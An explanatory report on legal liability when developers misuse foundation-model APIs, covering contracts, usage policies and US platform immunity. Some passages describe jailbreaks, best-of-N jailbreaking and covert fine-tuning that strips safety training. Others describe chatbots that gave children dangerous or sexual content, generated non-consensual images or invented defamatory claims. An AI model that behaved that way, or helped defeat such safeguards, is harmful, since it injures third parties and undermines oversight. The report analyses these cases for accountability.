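# Legal responsibility when a downstream developer misuses a foundation model API

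## Who are the parties, and what counts as misuse?

A foundation model is an AI model trained on very broad data and adaptable to many tasks, such as answering customers or editing photographs. The companies that train the most capable ones, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sell access to them, and other firms build products on them. When someone makes or uses such a product to hurt a third person, several companies have contributed to the harm, sometimes from different countries. Contracts, statutes and court rulings divide the responsibility among these companies, and the division differs between the United States, China and the European Union.

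### The supply chain

The *model provider* is the company that trains a model and offers access to it. A *downstream developer* is a firm or person who builds a product on a model that someone else trained, and the *end user* is whoever uses that product. A cloud host such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) may run the model in its own data centres and give the developer access to it. The victim of misuse may be the end user or someone who never used the product or agreed to any party's terms.

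*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes developers ranging from individuals and start-ups to multinationals. It cites Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which grew from just over 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 late that year. The paper reserves the term "downstream developer" for those who modify a model, either by training it further or by wrapping other software around it. A wider definition is more useful for questions of liability, since a firm can do harm by offering an unmodified model with a new interface and new advertising.

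Each party involved in deploying a foundation model can generally see and control only the part it manages. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a customer-service chatbot for which one organisation supplies the model, another hosts it, and a developer adds safety filters and company knowledge. The user's own behaviour shapes the chatbot further. A victim may have to ask three or four companies to find out what went wrong.

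### What happens when a developer sends a request

An API (application programming interface) lets a developer's software send requests to a model running on servers that the model provider or its cloud partner controls. The developer opens an account and receives an API key, a secret string that identifies the account with every request. Futurism reported that when the American consumer group PIRG tried the sign-up process at five companies, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI (the maker of Grok) asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked how the testers meant to use its models or whether the product was for minors. PIRG then built a simulated AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in under 15 minutes each.

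Once the product is running, an end user types a question or uploads a picture. The developer's software adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the end user normally doesn't see, and sends both to the model provider's servers, where automated filters may check them. The model generates its output on those servers, which return the text or image to the developer's software for display. The developer never holds the model's *weights*, the learned numbers that determine how it responds.

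The model provider keeps a good deal of control over how its model is used after it sells access. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* describes several safeguards. A provider can monitor for suspicious queries, require proof of age or profession before unlocking some capabilities, train the model to refuse certain requests, and watch for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round those refusals. It can also restrict or revoke a developer's access, including to any version the developer has customised. Ramakrishnan calls these safeguards "decidedly imperfect", citing the UK's AI Security Institute, which has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, but he still thinks they give substantial protection.

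The developer decides nearly everything the end user encounters. It writes the system prompt, designs the screen, chooses whether to check ages and writes the advertisements. Some model providers also let it fine-tune the model, which means training a derivative copy on its own examples. Fine-tuning can undo safety training. In one experiment that Williams and colleagues cite, researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's API until it followed harmful instructions. In another, fine-tuning on harmless, widely used data unintentionally weakened models' safeguards. The developer's advertising never passes through the API, so a model provider that inspects every request may see only a photograph and a short instruction. It would have to visit the developer's website to learn how the developer sells the product.

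How far back a model provider can review API traffic depends on its own terms. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Approved customers can have their content excluded from these logs. Under the strictest option, zero data retention, OpenAI keeps neither prompts nor responses after processing a request, and the customer becomes responsible for ensuring that its users follow OpenAI's policies. OpenAI still filters this traffic, using automated systems that evaluate each interaction individually, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

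Looking at requests one at a time misses some abuse. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will work. For that reason, Anthropic has required 30 days' data retention for its most capable models since June 2026, on every platform that sells them. In August 2026, OpenAI previewed software that looks for patterns across a customer's requests but shows OpenAI's staff only the category and severity of an alert, not the content. A model provider that says it did not know about some misuse may therefore have missed it partly because it had agreed not to keep or read certain data.

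When a developer uses a model through a cloud host, the host may hold the evidence of misuse instead of the model provider. AWS sells access to many companies' models through Amazon Bedrock and runs them in accounts that the model providers cannot enter, according to its *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that AWS polices misuse itself. It may scan for violations, store traffic from certain models for up to 30 days, ask customers for an explanation and suspend their access, and it does not share the stored material with the model provider. These arrangements change quickly. When AWS began offering Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, developers had to turn on a setting that let AWS share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic. A victim's lawyer would need the terms in force on the day of the harm, and might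 find that only the host still has a record.

### Downloadable weights

Some model providers publish a model's weights, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. The provider then has no traffic to log and no account to close. Anyone with a little technical skill can fine-tune the model to stop refusing requests, and Ramakrishnan stresses that nobody can reverse the release. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, says that providing access through an API gives a model's maker a high level of control over use, through both technical and legal restrictions, while a maker that sells direct access to the model has less control and knows less about what becomes of it.

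Open release lets outside researchers examine the model's workings, which an API rarely permits, and lets more firms compete. Some control over use may also remain, because a hosting company may run downloaded weights and sell API access to them, and that host can log use and cut off customers. But a victim's complaint against the company that published the weights has to be about its decision to publish, or about how it trained and tested the model beforehand. A company that sells API access could have intervened at any time before the harm, so the victim can ask why it did not.

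### Four kinds of misuse

Misuse is any use of a model that breaks the law or the model provider's *usage policy*, a contractual list of forbidden uses. Developers must follow this policy and usually pass it on to their users. The person misusing the model may be the developer or an end user whom the developer fails to stop.

Some products are built to do harm. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group that the company calls Storm-2139. Its members got into other customers' accounts with AI services, altered what the services would do, and resold the access with detailed instructions for making sexual images of celebrities without their consent. Some members wrote the tools, others adapted and sold them, and the buyers made the pictures. Microsoft sued ten unnamed defendants in Virginia in December 2024, won a court order that let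 it seize a website, and later named four people, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft had the money and investigators to do this, which a person shown in the pictures would probably lack.

More ordinary misuse comes from carelessness, when a developer who wants to run an honest business skimps on testing or safeguards. In November 2025 PIRG reported on Kumma, a teddy bear from the Singapore toymaker FoloToy that conversed using OpenAI's GPT-4o. The bear explained how to find and light matches and talked in depth about sex. OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). FoloToy stopped selling the bear during a safety review, according to OECD's *AI Teddy Bear Toy Pulled After Giving Harmful Instructions to Children* (2025). By the end of the month the toy was back on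 sale, its web portal offered customers OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1, and Futurism concluded that the suspension appeared to be over. OpenAI cut FoloToy off within days, but only after outsiders had published their findings, and the suspension seems to have been brief.

An end user can also misuse a legitimate product, for example by getting a homework helper to write threats against a classmate. The developer neither built nor advertised the product for that purpose, so the dispute will be about what the developer did to prevent the misuse. Well-documented cases that trace such misuse to a model accessed through an API are hard to find. Williams and colleagues observe that press coverage tends to focus on the misused system and leave out the underlying model, and without that information an outsider cannot tell whether a model provider was involved.

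Someone who steals a developer's API key can also send requests in that developer's name and at its expense. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for such credentials and victims with fraudulent cloud bills in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, reports that the charges sometimes passed $100,000 in a single day. The thieves may want more than free computing. Pogorelec (2026), in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, describes an autonomous hacking tool, sold in criminal forums, that runs on stolen keys. Storm-2139 also used customer credentials that its members had scraped from public sources, so a single operation can combine theft with a product built for harm. The developer whose key was stolen is a victim too, although it may have been careless with the key,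 and the model provider's records will at first point to that developer instead of the thief.

### The forms of legal responsibility

The law recognises several kinds of responsibility, and a company can avoid one but still have another. Suppose a talking toy tells a child how to light matches, and the child burns down a neighbour's shed.

A *regulatory duty* is an obligation that a company owes to the state whether or not anyone gets hurt, such as testing or documenting a product. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires companies that supply general-purpose AI models (models that can perform many tasks and fit into many systems) to give certain users information about them. If the toymaker neglects such a duty, a regulator can fine it, but the neighbour normally receives none of the money.

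*Civil liability* can compensate the neighbour for the shed. Under *negligence*, the neighbour must show that a company failed to take reasonable care, for example by not testing what the toy says about matches, and that this failure caused the fire. Under *strict liability*, the neighbour need not prove carelessness, and it may be enough that the toy was defective. *Secondary liability* applies to a company that helped, encouraged or profited from another person's wrong, often only if the company knew something about that wrong. Scholars disagree about which rule suits model providers. Ramakrishnan defends negligence, partly because it gives more weight to the benefits a risky activity brings to outsiders, but acknowledges that most legal writing on AI liability has taken the opposite view.

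If several companies are liable, a rule of *joint and several liability* lets the neighbour collect the whole sum from any one of them. That helps when the others are *judgment-proof*, meaning they are too poor to pay what a court awards or too hard to reach.

*Criminal guilt* leads to punishment by the state, and for serious offences prosecutors usually have to prove intent or knowledge. That is far easier to prove against the seller of a tool made for abuse than against a toymaker that tested its product too little.

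A *contract*, however, generally binds only those who agreed to it. AWS, for instance, makes its Bedrock customers responsible for what they and their end users enter and for the content they generate. A developer may also give its supplier an *indemnity*, a promise to cover the supplier's losses if an outsider sues. The neighbour, who signed nothing, can still sue either company. The contract then determines which company ultimately bears the cost, provided the one that made the promise can pay.

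*Immunity* can defeat a claim that would otherwise succeed. The important kind here is platform immunity, which protects services that carry other people's content. The main example is Section 230, a 1996 US statute that Congress wrote with websites and their users' posts in mind.

### The photo-app example

The following case is invented, though a US suit against xAI also concerns a third-party app. A small firm abroad opens an API account with a large model provider and pays to use an image model. It builds a photo editor on the model and advertises it as a way to undress people in pictures. A pupil installs the app and uploads an ordinary photograph of a classmate. The app sends the photograph, with the firm's own hidden instruction, to the provider's servers, where the model generates a fake nude. The app displays the image, the pupil shares it around the school, and the classmate wants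 compensation.

The firm designed its product to cause harm, and the pupil used it as advertised. Suing either would probably recover little, because the pupil has almost no money and the firm has few assets and is based in a country where a foreign judgment would be hard to enforce. The model provider can pay. It didn't write the advertisement or choose the photograph, and its usage policy forbids pictures like this one, but its servers generated the image and it could have closed the account.

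It is less clear whether the model provider could have noticed the misuse in time. OpenAI scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material, but a clothed school photograph would pass such a scan. To catch the misuse, a filter would have to detect the hidden instruction or the finished picture, or a person would have to check how the firm sells its app. The classmate's case would be considerably stronger if earlier victims had complained to the model provider or its software had already flagged the account. The proof would be in the provider's records, and if the provider deletes ordinary logs after 30 days, much of that proof could be gone before the classmate finds a lawyer.

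## What do the API contract and usage policy settle?

The API contract settles how the model provider and the downstream developer share costs between themselves. It incorporates the usage policy and covers who pays if an outsider sues, how much each company can claim from the other, and when the provider may cut off access. Most developers accept the standard terms with a click when they open an account.

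This section compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), the *Terms of Service* (2026) of SpaceXSI (SpaceX Super Intelligence, formerly xAI) and OpenAI's May 2025 Services Agreement. OpenAI revised its agreement in January 2026. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, an automated summary of the revision, lists the same damages cap, a copyright indemnity and a right to suspend customers, but does not cover the indemnity that developers gave OpenAI under the 2025 version.

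### Forbidden uses

The photo app would plainly break OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which have been in force since 20 November. They prohibit non-consensual intimate content, the sexualisation of anyone under 18, and the use of a person's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. They also ban harassment, fraud, malicious hacking and political campaigning, among other things.

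OpenAI allows some other uses on conditions. A developer whose product gives tailored advice that requires a licence must involve a licensed professional, and a human must review automated high-stakes decisions in areas such as housing, credit and medicine. According to *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, by the law firm Baker Donelson, Anthropic made similar changes in August 2025, and both companies stress human oversight in law, health care, finance and insurance.

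Providers have different rules on children's use. Google bars developers from using the Gemini API in any product aimed at under-18s or likely to attract them, which would rule out a talking teddy bear regardless of what it says. OpenAI's 2025 agreement let minors use its services with a parent's consent, so a toymaker could comply with OpenAI's contract but breach Google's with the same toy.

### Responsibility for the developer's users

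All four companies make the developer responsible for what its users do. SpaceXSI's terms are the most explicit. They say that SpaceXSI has no contract with the end users and that the developer is "fully responsible and liable" for everything those users do. The developer must also keep enforceable terms with its users that protect SpaceXSI at least as well as SpaceXSI's own terms do, and must promptly cut off an offending user if SpaceXSI reasonably asks. So the maker of the photo app can't defend itself against its supplier by blaming the pupil.

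Anthropic requires developers to warn users that factual statements in the output may be false, and to answer reasonable questions about the developers' identity and how they use the model. It also holds developers responsible for all activity under their accounts, so a developer whose API key was stolen would start at a disadvantage in any dispute with Anthropic over what the thief did.

Google leaves the choice of safety settings to the developer, although it may review applications that loosen them. The developer is responsible for its own use of the generated content and for its use by anyone the developer shares it with.

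### Warranties and caps on damages

A warranty is a promise about the quality of what a company sells, and model providers promise very little. OpenAI and SpaceXSI warrant that their services will broadly match their technical documentation. If SpaceXSI's service falls short, SpaceXSI must try to fix it or let the customer leave with a refund of unused fees. Its warranty doesn't cover problems caused by the model's output or the developer's own product. Anthropic gives no performance warranty. A developer whose customer-service bot gives dangerous advice would therefore struggle to recover its losses from the model provider for breach of warranty, even if the fault lay in the model.

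If a developer does have a claim, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXSI all cap it at twelve months' fees and generally exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. The caps apply to both sides, but some exceptions favour the provider. SpaceXSI removes the cap for a developer that breaks the acceptable use policy. OpenAI's 2025 agreement let OpenAI claim indirect losses from a developer that broke its use restrictions, though the overall cap could still apply. OpenAI and SpaceXSI also lift the cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct by either side, whereas Anthropic makes an exception only for indemnities.

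The Gemini terms contain neither a cap nor an indemnity of their own. Developers must accept Google's general API terms alongside them.

### Who indemnifies whom

Model providers promise to protect their customers against one type of lawsuit, intellectual-property claims over generated output. Anthropic had joined Microsoft, Adobe, OpenAI, Google and others in making this promise by the end of 2023, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. These early promises generally excluded users of free versions.

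Under the current terms, Anthropic will defend a paying developer against a claim that the model's output or training data violates someone's intellectual property. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) give API customers similar cover for output. Google Cloud offers an indemnity for Gemini and its image and video models when used through Vertex AI, but only for generally available versions.

The exceptions are wide, and several of them bear hardest on firms that build products. OpenAI withdraws the cover in six situations:

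- The developer or its users knew, or should have known, that the output was infringing or likely to be.
- They disabled or ignored OpenAI's filters or other safety features.
- Someone modified the output or combined it with products from another company.
- They had no right to use the input or the fine-tuning files.
- The claim concerns trademarks and the use of the output in trade.
- The output came from a third party's offering.

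App developers nearly always combine the output with their own software, so the third exception could remove much of the protection. SpaceXSI goes further and excludes claims to the extent that they arise from products customers build on its API, so its indemnity is most useful to businesses that use the model internally.

None of these promises covers bodily injury, harassment or the loss of privacy. If an honest developer's chatbot hurts someone because of a flaw in the model, the developer has no indemnity from its supplier.

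The developer's promise to the model provider is usually broader. OpenAI's 2025 agreement required developers to cover any third-party claim related to their applications, even if they had broken no rule. SpaceXSI has a similar clause that also covers claims arising from a customer's choice to have its data deleted immediately. Anthropic asks for less. Developers must cover claims about their inputs and about uses that break its policies, except to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, violation of law or breach of contract.

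That last exclusion could matter a great deal in a misuse case, because a victim who sues the model provider will normally allege that the provider itself did something wrong, such as ignoring complaints. A developer with an Anthropic contract could refuse to pay for that part of the claim, although the two companies might well disagree about whether ordinary carelessness is a "violation of law". SpaceXSI's indemnity has no such exclusion. But Texas law governs its contract, and Texas courts enforce a promise to cover another company's own negligence only when the contract states this expressly. SpaceXSI's indemnity clause does not mention SpaceXSI's negligence, so a developer would have a good argument for refusing to pay under that contract too.

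### What the contract means for the victim

The classmate in the photo-app example never agreed to these terms. If she has a valid claim against the model provider, the provider can't limit her compensation to the fees that the app's maker paid. It also can't hold her to the arbitration clauses that OpenAI and Anthropic use, or to SpaceXSI's requirement that customers sue in Wichita County, Texas, without a jury and within two years and a day. But if she has her own account with the provider, the provider may argue that its consumer terms restrict how and where she can sue.

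She could not sue for breach of the acceptable use policy either, because SpaceXSI states that outsiders gain no rights under its agreement. The policy exists partly to prevent harm to people like her, but at most she could cite it as evidence that the company foresaw this kind of harm.

The indemnity is worth only as much as the app's maker can pay. Suppose the maker pays the model provider $600 a month and has $20,000 in total. The classmate sues the provider and wins $500,000, and the provider spends another $200,000 on lawyers. Under an indemnity like SpaceXSI's, assuming it covers the whole claim, the provider can demand $700,000 from the maker, because the twelve-month cap, which would be $7,200, does not apply to indemnities. But the provider can recover at most $20,000 and must bear the other $680,000 itself.

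Now suppose the developer is a large retailer, and a customer misused its photo-editing feature. The retailer can pay the full $700,000, so the model provider loses nothing. The same clause therefore protects a provider well against the mistakes of its richest customers, but hardly at all against those of customers who can't pay a judgment. These may include the developers most likely to build an abusive app.

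The contract can also hurt the victim indirectly by limiting what evidence survives. SpaceXSI normally deletes inputs and outputs within 30 days, with exceptions for matters such as suspected abuse. But it tells developers not to knowingly submit personal data except through its zero-retention API, which erases everything within an hour. SpaceXSI warns customers that it cannot recover this material, even for a court. A photograph of an identifiable pupil would ordinarily count as personal data, so if the app's maker followed this rule, SpaceXSI would have no copy of the picture or the hidden instruction by the time anyone complained.

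### Suspension and enforcement

The model provider's quickest remedy is to stop serving the developer. Anthropic may suspend a customer if it reasonably believes that the customer or one of the customer's users is breaking Anthropic's rules. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, OpenAI could first ask the developer to remove an offending user, and could suspend the developer for a violation, without notice where necessary. SpaceXSI may block particular requests immediately. It must normally give the developer at least two business days to fix a breach before suspending the account, but this grace period doesn't apply to illegal activity or repeated serious violations.

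Anthropic and SpaceXSI both disclaim liability in their terms for the consequences of a mistaken suspension, so a developer that loses a week's sales to one probably can't recover the loss. These clauses allow the provider to suspend a developer but don't require it to, so a victim who thinks the provider should have acted sooner needs a legal basis outside the contract.

Until October 2022, developers had to wait for OpenAI to approve their applications before launch, according to the changelog in its usage policies. The following month OpenAI stopped requiring them to register applications and said it would rely on automated and manual monitoring. Since November 2026 it has again required prior approval, but only for intermediaries that give other people direct access to its models. An app that uses a model to power its own features doesn't need this approval, so the photo app could launch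 without anyone at OpenAI having looked at it.

Enforcement therefore tends to come after launch, and in the best-known cases it came after publicity. In January 2024 OpenAI removed the account of Delphi, a start-up that had built a chatbot imitating the US presidential candidate Dean Phillips for a group supporting his campaign. The Washington Post had already written about the project. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* still ban producing or distributing campaign messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The toymaker FoloToy also lost its access only after PIRG published its tests of the Kumma bear.

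The two cases show that suspension is a limited remedy, because it stops future requests through that account but doesn't compensate anyone already harmed. They can't establish how often OpenAI catches misuse on its own, since quiet suspensions rarely make the news.

A model provider can also sue a user for breach of its terms, as xAI did in July 2026. This contract claim is straightforward because the provider needs to prove only that the user accepted the terms and broke them. Any damages would go to xAI, however, and an individual user may be no better able to pay than the maker of the photo app.

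People suing xAI over images that Grok generated can argue that even if a user broke the contract by requesting an image, xAI trained the model, ran it and chose its filters. Threatening to suspend users also proved a weak safeguard. In the winter of 2025–26, Grok kept producing sexualised images of real people after xAI said it would suspend those who requested them. A court could agree with xAI that the user broke the contract and still find that xAI failed in its own duty to the person in the picture.

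## Does US platform immunity cover what a model generates?

Section 230, the US platform immunity statute, can bar a claim before a court examines the model provider's own conduct. To get this protection, the provider has to persuade the court that someone else created what its model generated. Trial courts have mostly been sceptical of that argument, and several AI companies have defended themselves without it.

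### What the defendant has to show

Section 230 bars a claim only if the case meets three conditions. The first is that the defendant provides or uses an "interactive computer service", which the statute defines as any information service, system or "access software provider" that lets multiple users reach a computer server. A model provider's API fits this definition easily because many developers use it to reach the provider's servers.

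The claim must also treat the defendant as the *publisher or speaker* of information. A libel claim does this explicitly, but courts look at a claim's substance rather than its name. In *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), an underage boy who was assaulted by men he met on a dating app argued that the company should have warned him of the danger. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that Section 230 barred most of his claims.

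A victim may do better by suing over the design of the company's own product. In August 2025 a federal judge in Rhode Island allowed a man to sue the company behind an anonymous tip line that someone had used to send police false reports about him. The judge reasoned that the suit concerned how the company had developed and marketed its product. Eric Goldman, a law professor who tracks these cases, writes in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* on his blog that he thinks the ruling is clearly wrong.

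Finally, the information must come from "another information content provider". A content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. Two companies can therefore both be content providers of the same picture, and a company that helped create it loses the immunity even if someone else did most of the work. Most of the argument about AI concerns this third condition.

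The defendant must prove all this. In *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), Judge Richard Seeborg of the US District Court for the Northern District of California explained that he could grant an early motion to dismiss only if the complaint itself established the defence, so a plaintiff can survive the motion by alleging facts that put the defence in dispute.

Section 230 gives no immunity against some kinds of claim, whatever the defendant did. It does not affect federal criminal law, including the chapter on the sexual exploitation of children. Since 2018 it has also allowed certain civil suits and state prosecutions over sex trafficking. Intellectual property claims are exempt too, but courts disagree about which rights count. The Ninth Circuit includes only federal rights, such as patents, copyrights and trademarks. In *Suddeth*, financial advisers sued under state laws protecting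 a person's name and likeness, and their claims failed under that reading. Goldman notes that courts elsewhere have not widely accepted it, so someone whose face appears in a fake image may have a better claim outside the Ninth Circuit.

A separate provision protects companies that in good faith restrict access to material they consider objectionable. A model provider could try to rely on it if a developer sued over a blocked request. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a federal court in California found that a platform keeps its immunity when it uses generative AI to moderate users' posts, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026).

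### Neutral tools and material contributions

Nearly every website shapes its users' content a little, such as by resizing photographs, so courts ask whether the defendant *materially contributed* to what made the content unlawful. The test comes from a 2008 Ninth Circuit case about Roommates.com, a service that matched people looking for housing. The site required users to disclose protected characteristics, such as their sex, through drop-down menus. According to Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot*, the court found that this gave the company an active role in creating discriminatory content.

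Under the same opinion, a website loses its immunity if its edits make a post libellous, for example by deleting the word "not" from a sentence saying that a man did not steal a painting. It keeps its immunity if it only corrects the spelling in a post that was already libellous.

A tool is *neutral* if it works the same way for lawful and unlawful content and the user supplies whatever is illegal. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), a mother sued the company that ran a website whose features had helped her son find the drugs that killed him. The Ninth Circuit held that the company was immune because those features only helped users communicate and were not themselves content.

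Courts disagree about when software counts as neutral, even ordinary recommendation software. In 2019, the federal appeals court in New York held that Facebook was immune for recommending a terrorist group's posts. In 2024, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that TikTok was not immune for recommending a dangerous "blackout challenge" video to a child. A model provider can't be sure of the same result in every court, and generating a picture is a bigger contribution than recommending one.

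### Who creates the output?

One argument against immunity is that models create new content, whereas a search engine shows the user a page that someone else wrote. A language model composes a new sequence of words, and an image model generates a new picture. Chris Cox, the former congressman who wrote Section 230 with Ron Wyden, told The Washington Post in March 2023 that the statute would be no defence when ChatGPT creates unlawful content.

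Justice Neil Gorsuch had made a similar point a month earlier, during the Supreme Court's hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*. He said that AI now generates poetry and polemics, which goes beyond picking, choosing, analysing or digesting content and so is not protected. Those activities come from the statute's definition of an access software provider. Neither comment binds a court. Gorsuch was thinking aloud, the Court decided the case without interpreting Section 230, and a legislator's later opinion has little legal weight. But the statutory words "in whole or in part" support both men's view.

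Supporters of immunity reply that a model generates content only when a user prompts it. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, of the law firm Katten, argue that AI output depends on what the user types and that the tool works the same way whether the user's purpose is lawful or not, so it is neutral by the logic of *Dyroff*. American Action Forum's *Section 230 in the Era of Generative AI* reports a related argument, that a model's developer did not create the specific content it generates. The model also learned from material that other people wrote or drew, so even the parts of the output that the user did not supply originate with other people.

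The statute's definition of access software providers includes companies whose tools "organize, reorganize, or translate content", which suggests that Congress expected some processing to remain immune. There is also a policy argument for immunity. *Generative AI Will Break the Internet*, an article in a Harvard law journal, predicted that courts would deny immunity to AI systems that materially contribute to content, and that the added legal risk would slow the growth of such systems.

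The argument from user input is strong for some outputs and weak for others. If a user asks a model to translate a libellous letter, the libel comes from the letter. But when a user asks who a person is and the model invents a criminal record, the user has supplied only a name. The activist Robby Starbuck alleges in a complaint that Google's AI tools generated accusations of sexual assault against him, invented an ex-wife and fabricated sources for these claims. If he is right, it is hard to identify anyone other than Google who provided the accusations. It doesn't help Google much that some of the words appeared in training data, because no one had put them together to accuse him.

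Meeting the definition of an access software provider helps a company qualify as an interactive computer service, but to receive immunity it must still show that the unlawful information came from someone else. A service that translates other people's text could often show this, but one that produces a new allegation could not.

### What courts have held

The most direct rulings concern Meta's advertising tools. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest sued because scammers had impersonated him in advertisements for sham cryptocurrency investments. He alleged that Meta's software determined how the finished advertisements looked and automatically optimised them for their audience. The court refused to dismiss the case under Section 230 because the parties disagreed about how much Meta had contributed to the advertisements.

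*Bouck v. Meta*, decided on 24 March 2026, went further. Scammers used Facebook and Instagram ads to draw investors into WhatsApp groups that promoted a Chinese penny stock, which soon became almost worthless. The investors alleged that the scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates new text and images for advertisers. In their complaint, they counted at least 86 variations of ads featuring Savita Subramanian, a well-known market analyst at Bank of America.

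The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reproduces much of Judge Seeborg's order. Meta argued that its tools were neutral and that the scammers had supplied everything offensive. Seeborg pointed to an experiment in which a Reuters journalist asked the tool for an advertisement about making 10% weekly returns. The tool produced that line but also offered a "proven system" for earning steady weekly income, which the journalist had not mentioned. Seeborg accepted that the tool needed the scammers' inspiration, but held that the language was still Meta's creation. If the investors could prove their allegations, Meta would have no immunity.

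On the same day, Seeborg reached the opposite result in *Suddeth*. The advisers in that case complained that scammers had used their names and faces in advertisements and that Meta's software had spread them, but did not allege that Meta had helped to make the advertisements. He therefore applied *Dyroff* and held that Section 230 barred most of the claims, though he let the advisers amend their complaint. Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit*, reported that Meta was relying on the immunity again that August. The two orders are easy to compare because the judge, the company and the type of fraud were the same. The cases differed in whether Meta's AI had generated the advertisements or only distributed them.

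*Bouck* is a limited precedent because Seeborg was ruling on allegations and a trial court's decision doesn't bind other judges. Baran and colleagues, who mistakenly place the ruling in California's Central District, say it was unprecedented in treating AI output as the platform's own creation. They think Seeborg could have stopped at material contribution. They say a company that only contributed to a false advertisement would normally be liable for helping the advertiser, which requires proof of knowledge, whereas a company that created the advertisement might be liable directly, and a federal false-advertising claim doesn't require proof of intent.

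The investors' success was also brief, because in June 2026 Seeborg dismissed their case under a 1998 law that blocks many securities class actions based on state law. He reasoned that if Meta had created the false statements, the suit was about Meta's misrepresentations in connection with a share purchase, which the 1998 law does not allow. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that the argument that overcame Section 230 also defeated the rest of the case. In July another judge in the same court dismissed two similar suits on the same ground. A victim of a fake nude would not face this obstacle, but she too would have to prove a complete claim after defeating the immunity.

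A procedural ruling may matter as much to model providers as these decisions. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta* that a company can't appeal immediately when a trial judge denies it Section 230 immunity. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) criticises the ruling for reducing the immunity to a defence against liability, when much of its value lay in ending suits early. *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (Cope, 2026) warns that services of every size will face longer and more expensive cases. The ruling will also delay appellate guidance on generative AI in the states where many of the largest AI companies are based.

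### AI companies that have not relied on Section 230

Several AI companies have not raised Section 230 in cases where it would have been valuable. Google asked a Delaware court to dismiss Starbuck's libel suit, arguing that he had not shown damage, publication to anyone else, or knowledge or recklessness on Google's part. It did not invoke Section 230, and it assumed for the purposes of its motion that AI output can be defamatory. Judge Adams rejected all three arguments in July 2026 (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*). Google may still raise the immunity later, so leaving it out of the motion was not a formal concession.

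*Walters v. OpenAI* also ended without a ruling on Section 230. Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, sued after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzling from a non-profit. AI Standard of Care recounts that the court refused to dismiss the case. In May 2025 the court gave judgment for OpenAI on ordinary libel grounds. One ground was that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position, who had seen OpenAI's warnings about errors, would not have taken the output as fact.

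Character.AI, whose chatbot a mother blames for her son's suicide, had not claimed the immunity either when Fortune (2025) covered the case. One interviewee took this as a sign that such companies doubt the defence would work. That is plausible, and it matches the view in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion with the law professor Eugene Volokh, that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. But a company may also have tactical reasons for not claiming immunity. A company that wants to argue that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as the company's own speech can't comfortably also argue that the output came from someone else.

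xAI's dispute with Minnesota shows how awkward this can become for both sides. In July 2026 xAI sued to block the state's ban on "nudification" technology, claiming a free-speech right in what Grok generates. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion* (2026) replies that any speech belongs to Grok's users and that xAI only supplies a tool. A court that accepted this might make it easier for xAI to argue in another case that its users are the "other" content providers. The two questions are still distinct, since a company can help to create a picture without expressing any view of its own. Crowell & Moring warn that companies whose AI features produce new material could lose both protections.

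### Can the developer be the "other" content provider?

In *Forrest* and *Bouck*, Meta owned both the AI tool and the platform that displayed the results. An API separates these roles. The model provider can argue that the unlawful content came from the downstream developer that wrote the system prompt, the end user who typed the request, or both.

The developer and the user can both be content providers, but more than one party can be responsible for the same information, so the model provider still has to show that it did not help to create the part that makes the output unlawful. Its defence is therefore strongest when the model only repeats what it was given. Suppose a user pastes a letter that falsely accuses a neighbour of theft into a developer's letter-formatting app. The accusation is entirely the user's if the model only corrects the punctuation, but if the model adds a detail about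 what the neighbour stole, the model provider will find it much harder to claim immunity.

The model provider neither writes nor carries the advertisements on the developer's own website, so a victim who complains about them needs to sue the developer or perhaps the company that hosts the page. That host would have a conventional Section 230 defence.

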